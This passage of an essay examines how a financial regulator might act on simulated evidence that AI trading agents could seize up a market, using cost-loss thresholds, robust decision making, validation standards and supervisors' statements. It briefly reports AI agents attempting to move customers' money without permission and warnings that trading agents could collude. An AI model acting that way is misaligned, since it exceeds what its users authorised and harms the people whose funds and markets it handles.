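The philosopher Heather Douglas gives a stronger reply, that values affect the work long before anyone calculates a probability. One of her examples in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. Somebody had to classify the borderline slides, and a mistake could lead to needless regulation if they were called cancerous or leave people exposed if they were called harmless.

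The invented team would face a similar choice if, in 15 of its 90 simulated seizures, several AI agents gave answers that the program could not turn into orders. Counting those runs as seizures keeps the failure rate at 90 in 100, while counting them as runs without a seizure lowers it to 75 in 100 and reduces the simulation's ten-year estimate from 30% to 25%.

Douglas thinks values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but must not replace it. A team that fears crashes could count the doubtful runs as seizures if it disclosed this, but it could not delete runs in which the market stayed calm. Betz, who defends value-free science, answers that scientists can hedge, for instance by reporting a range of 25–30%. That works for one doubtful choice, but a large simulation contains hundreds, and the team can't report every combination. It should at least settle the most important choices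 with the regulator in advance.

### A threshold from costs and losses

A council deciding whether to salt its roads faces a small version of the regulator's problem. Salting costs less than the accidents that ice would cause. If salt prevents all of those accidents, the council saves money on average by salting whenever the chance of ice is greater than the cost of salting divided by the cost of the accidents.

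Most safeguards only reduce a risk. Let p be the probability of the failure, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of the safeguard and R the proportion of the risk that it removes. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is pL. With it, the regulator pays C and still expects to lose (1 − R)pL. The safeguard is worth having if

C + (1 − R)pL < pL,

which simplifies to

p > C / (L × R).

Suppose a seizure in the invented market would cost $5 billion, and an automatic pause in trading would halve the risk at a cost of $50 million over the ten years. The threshold for action is then 50/(5,000 × 0.5) = 2%. The earlier estimate combined the simulation's 30% with a 1% risk in case the simulation is wrong. That estimate, 6.8%, and its whole interval are well above the threshold.

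The calculation also gives the minimum trust in the simulation that would justify the pause. If a regulator's trust in the simulation is t, the probability of a seizure is 0.30t + 0.01(1 − t), which exceeds 2% when t is above about 3.4%. Above that level, the regulator should choose the pause even if they think the simulation is very probably wrong.

| Cost of measure | Risk removed | Probability needed | Trust in the simulation needed |
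|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Half | 2% | 3.4% |
| $250 million | Half | 10% | 31% |
| $1 billion | All | 20% | 66% |
| $1 billion | Half | 40% | No level is enough |

The last measure is not justified even if the regulator trusts the simulation completely, because the simulation implies only a 30% chance of a seizure. Further validation could not change that. To justify acting, the regulator would need a cheaper or more effective measure, or a reason to think the loss would be larger.

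These figures assume that the pause works whatever causes the seizure. If it works only against the mechanism in the simulation, the benefit is $750 million multiplied by t, and the trust needed rises to 6.7%. The benefits of different measures also overlap. Once the pause has halved a 6.8% risk, the remaining expected loss is $170 million, so no further measure is worth more than that.

The $5 billion is partly a value judgement too. A crash that wipes out people's pensions may be worse than the same loss spread across large banks, and the safeguard may protect people other than those who pay for it. A regulator who gave the loss twice the weight would halve every probability in the table.

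### Robust decision making

Some officials will not accept any of these probabilities. Robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and his colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, lets analysts start from the policies and look for the conditions under which each would do badly. It has five steps:

1. List the possible policies, the uncertainties, the outcomes that matter and a model that connects them.
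2. Simulate every policy in a large number of plausible futures, without saying how likely each future is.
3. Calculate each policy's regret in each future, which is its cost minus the cost of whichever policy would have been best there.
4. Search the results for the conditions that make a promising policy fail.
5. Redesign the policy to cope with those conditions, and repeat.

Three futures are enough to show how the analysis works, though a real one might use thousands. In the first, no seizure would occur. In the second, AI agents would cause one, and in the third, lenders would cause one by cutting off every trader. Suppose the $50 million pause prevents half of all seizures, whatever their cause. Suppose also that a cap on AI trading costs $1 billion and prevents every seizure that AI agents would cause, but none that lenders would cause. The table gives the average cost in millions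 of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | No seizure coming | AI agents would cause one | Lenders would cause one | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 5,000 (4,000) | 5,000 (2,450) | 4,000 |
| Pause | 50 (50) | 2,550 (1,550) | 2,550 (0) | 1,550 |
| Cap | 1,000 (1,000) | 1,000 (0) | 6,000 (3,450) | 3,450 |

The pause is the best policy in only one of the three futures, but it is not terrible in any of them. The cap does poorly in the future where lenders are nervous.

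Now that the regulator knows which probabilities matter, it can use them. On average, the cap does better than the pause only if a seizure caused by AI agents is at least 38 percentage points more likely than one caused by lenders. Officials who disagree about whether the probability of a seizure caused by AI agents is 5% or 30% can therefore agree on the pause. They could then redesign the pause, for example by adding a cap that takes effect only if the AI share passes 25% and tests show that deployed agents sell heavily when prices fall.

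RAND researchers have used the method in planning for the Colorado River, to find the combinations of low flow and long drought that would leave the region short of water. Hydrologists have a long record of river flows to help them choose plausible futures, but nobody has a comparable record for AI traders. The choice of futures can decide the result. If the analyst in the invented case had left out the lenders, the largest regret would have been $1 billion for the cap and $1.55 billion for the pause, and the cap would have looked better.

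### When to wait for more information

The regulator could also wait for better evidence. Suppose an experiment could establish for certain whether the simulation is right, and the regulator's trust in it is currently 20%. Buying the pause now gives an expected total cost of $220 million, made up of $50 million for the pause and $170 million for the risk that remains. If the regulator runs the experiment first, there are two possible results:

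- The simulation is right (20%). The regulator buys the pause and expects a total cost of $800 million.
- The simulation is wrong (80%). The regulator does nothing and expects a loss of $50 million.

The average is $200 million, so the experiment is worth up to $20 million, provided no seizure happens while it runs. A real experiment would be less conclusive and so worth less. If it could lower the regulator's trust only from 20% to 10%, it would be worth nothing for this decision, because the pause would still be worth its cost.

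Waiting does little harm while AI agents do little of the trading, since the estimates assume a share of 45%. It does more harm as the share grows. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows whether it needs controlling. By the time they know, control has become difficult and expensive. If trading firms have laid off their human traders by the time the AI share reaches 35%, a 40% cap will cost far more than it would have earlier.

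Reversible measures avoid some of this difficulty because the regulator can act while still learning. Suppose the regulator can withdraw the pause, which costs $5 million a year. If an experiment shows after one year that the simulation is wrong, withdrawing the pause saves $45 million and gives up protection worth about $22.5 million. If the regulator had instead spent $50 million on equipment on the first day, the same result would come too late to save any of the money.

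US regulators took roughly this approach after the 2010 flash crash. Within weeks they began a pilot scheme for pausing trading in individual shares. In 2013 they began to replace it with limits on how far a price can move within a few minutes, and they made those limits permanent only in 2019.

A reversible measure also does less damage if it backfires. On 4 January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced a market-wide circuit breaker, which paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market that day and again on 7 January, and the authorities then suspended the circuit breaker. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the market shut. If so, the circuit breaker had increased the risk it was meant to reduce, and R was negative.

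A temporary measure should have an expiry date because it can be hard to remove once firms have built their systems around it. The invented team's 40% cap is less drastic than it looks because it restricts nobody while AI agents do only a few per cent of the trading, and the regulator could revise it before that changes. Some firms might still cancel investments because of the cap.

### Standards that rise with the stakes

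In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for deciding how much validation a simulation of a medical device needs before anyone relies on it. The analyst first states the question and what part the simulation will play in answering it. The analyst then rates model influence (how heavily the decision depends on the simulation compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how much harm a wrong decision could do). The higher these ratings are, the more thorough the validation has to be.

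Tina Morrison and her colleagues applied the standard in 2019 to a simulation of how a pump damages red blood cells. They considered using the simulation for a pump that keeps blood flowing during heart surgery and for one that supports a failing heart for much longer. The second use required stronger evidence because a mistake could do more harm.

In 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance for device makers that builds on V&V 40. The guidance lists eight categories of evidence and keeps calibration separate from validation. One category covers known phenomena that a model reproduces even though nobody built them in. A market simulation could provide this kind of evidence if, for example, its traders' own behaviour produced volatility clustering, but not if the modeller had copied the clustering from real returns.

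An error in the simulation can do little harm if the hypothetical regulator only uses it to help choose the next experiment. If the simulation is the sole reason for a cap, both model influence and the consequence of an error are high. The regulator can reduce the simulation's influence, and so the standard it has to meet, by gathering other evidence, such as direct tests of how deployed agents respond to a fall in prices.

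NASA wrote its own standard, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage to the wing's heat-resistant tiles. Crater predicted that the foam could have gone through them. The engineers discounted this result, partly because Crater had usually overestimated damage. But the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces in the tests behind the program. The fatal hole was in the wing's leading edge, which had panels of a different material.

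Under the 2008 version of the standard, assessors score a simulation from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors, including verification, validation and the quality of the input data. For validation, a 4 requires agreement with data from the real system in operation, and a 2 requires agreement with experiments on simpler problems. The invented team's simulation could not score a 4 because no market full of AI agents exists, but good laboratory experiments might earn it a 2 or a 3.

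These standards seem to conflict with the cost-loss formula, because V&V 40 requires stronger evidence for a simulation when the consequences are more serious, while the formula lowers the probability needed to act when the loss is larger. They differ because the simulations have different purposes. Device makers mostly use simulations to show that a product is safe, so a strict standard protects patients. The invented team uses its simulation to warn of a danger, and a strict standard would make it easier to ignore a correct warning, as the engineers did with Crater. If a trading firm offers a simulation as proof that its agents are harmless, the regulator should apply a standard at least as strict as the one for devices.

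### What supervisors are doing

Financial supervisors have so far concentrated on gathering evidence and rehearsing. The Bank of England is the most active of those discussed here. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee dated 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected the committee's charge that the Bank had taken a "wait and see" approach. She wrote that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would create systemic risk, but that the risks could increase rapidly.

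Breeden went further at a conference in June. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she asked whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for simulation work, not as a proposal. She also thought it unrealistic to expect a human to check an agent's every action. Human review is one of the simplest safeguards, but a person who had to approve each sale would be least able to keep up during a crash.

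The simulation work she had in mind includes Project Logos, which the Bank for International Settlements runs with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), it will compare portfolio managers built on language models with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The project could measure whether AI agents that receive bad news move into other shares or out of shares altogether, which is one of the measurements missing from the market simulations examined earlier. It was still under way in June and had not published results.

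The Bank's planned stress tests cover several dangers that are easy to confuse. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience will include a scenario about the most capable AI models. It covers cyber attacks and disrupted services, so it would not show what happens when trading agents react to one another.

A test of the second kind is less certain. In October, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, reported that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exploratory scenario, an exercise in which banks, insurers and funds work through the same hypothetical crisis. The story relied on unnamed sources, one of whom said the Bank had not decided anything. Such an exercise would need much less evidence than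 a cap. The crisis has to be severe but plausible, so a well-supported possibility claim would be enough.

*BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reports that Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament in October 2025 that AI in financial markets posed no systemic risk at the time. A year later, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported Hall's warning that such agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Both statements can be true while few agents trade on their own, since the first concerns present risk and the second possible future risk. Business Quarter reports the committee's position that safeguards should develop as firms give agents more authority. In the Bank's latest survey, 46% of firms that completed the full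 questionnaire had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy.

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr discussed AI's risks to financial stability in a November speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026). EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports his concern that agents might notice signs of trouble at a bank and move their customers' deposits automatically, leaving the bank and its regulators less time to respond. This would be an emergent interaction failure, because each agent might be acting sensibly to protect its own customer. Barr also said that traders who rely on a few similar models could react alike to news, though generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

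Barr's proposed safeguards include explicit consent for specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do, according to a Hong Kong news report, 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026). Requiring consent would stop agents from moving money without permission, which some large banks have already caught them attempting. It would do less to stop a run in which every customer had given permission. An hourly limit on how much an agent can transfer would address such a run more directly.

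### False alarms, interested modellers and tiny probabilities

People who work in finance often think these dangers are remote. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that human traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, cites technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as obstacles to a run in the near future. The traders have a stake in the answer, but they also know their markets. The objection is mainly about timing, so it is a better argument for measures that take effect once AI reaches a certain share of activity than for doing nothing.

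A regulator who follows the cost-loss formula should expect many false alarms. If the chance of a seizure is 6.8%, about 93 out of 100 such pauses would be false alarms. The hundred pauses would cost $5 billion and prevent about $17 billion of losses. But if the true average probability were 1%, they would prevent only $2.5 billion, half of what they cost. Alarming simulations take little effort to produce, so this could easily happen. The regulator can't count crashes that didn't occur, but it can check whether modellers' smaller predictions come true, such as how many agents stop buying after a 5% fall.

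Modellers' interests also affect how strong their results are as evidence, though they don't show that a result is false. A simulated collapse attracts attention and funding, while a firm that sells trading agents would prefer a simulation in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose the regulator thinks the market is equally likely to be fragile or stable. If a research team would announce a seizure 95% of the time in a fragile market and 80% of the time in a stable one, its announcement raises the probability of fragility only from 50% to 54%. If a vendor would report a seizure 50% of the time in a fragile market and 5% of the time in a stable one, its report raises the probability from 50% to 91%. The regulator could improve the research team's evidence by paying for the work regardless of the result and by giving the program to critics who want to find flaws in it.

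The formula also seems to let anyone justify any safeguard by naming a large enough loss. If someone claims that a crash would destroy $100 trillion, a $50 million safeguard that halves the risk is worth buying even if the probability of a crash is one in a million. This resembles Pascal's mugging, a problem that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger promises his victim a vast reward for handing over his wallet. However small the chance that the mugger is honest, he can promise a reward large enough to make the trade look worthwhile.

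Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain level. This rule gives strange results when small risks add up. If a market has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seizing up on any trading day, a regulator who ignores anything below 1 in 10,000 would ignore the risk every day. But over ten years, or about 2,500 trading days, the risk is about 2.5%, which is enough to justify the pause.

A better reply is that nobody can estimate a probability of one in a million for an event like this, because the estimate would depend almost entirely on guesses about what happens if the model is wrong. The safeguard might also have a one in a million chance of causing the catastrophe, which could eliminate the expected benefit. China's circuit breaker, for example, may have worsened a market fall. The regulator should therefore ask for positive evidence that the mechanism exists and that the safeguard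 would work against it. The invented case does not depend on tiny probabilities, since the estimate is several per cent and a large market could plausibly suffer the loss.

### Matching the action to the evidence

Regulators can take many steps before they limit anyone's trading. Hall told Parliament that if the Bank saw a problem, it would tend to raise it with the firms involved first and then speak to regulators. The table starts with steps like these and ends with binding limits. A regulator could reasonably adopt a very cheap safeguard on weaker evidence than the table suggests, or demand stronger evidence before adopting an expensive one.

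| Evidence | Action it can support | Reason to withdraw or revise it |
|---|---|---|
| A checked simulation shows that the failure is possible | Collect data on which firms use AI agents, which models they run and how much they trade; include the failure in a stress-test scenario | The failure depends on an assumption that is false in the real market |
| Deployed agents react alike in controlled tests | Tell firms, issue guidance and ask for tests of agents in groups | Newer agents react differently from one another |
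| One safeguard does well across rival models and plausible assumptions | Introduce it if it is cheap and reversible, such as a trading pause, with an expiry date | The safeguard makes people sell sooner, or a cheaper one works as well |
| Published predictions come true as the AI share rises | Set a temporary limit somewhat above the current share and review it at each step | The predictions fail at the next step |
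| Independent models agree closely on a threshold, their predictions have succeeded near it, and the expected benefit exceeds the cost | Impose a binding long-term cap | The agents or the market change so much that the old evidence no longer applies |
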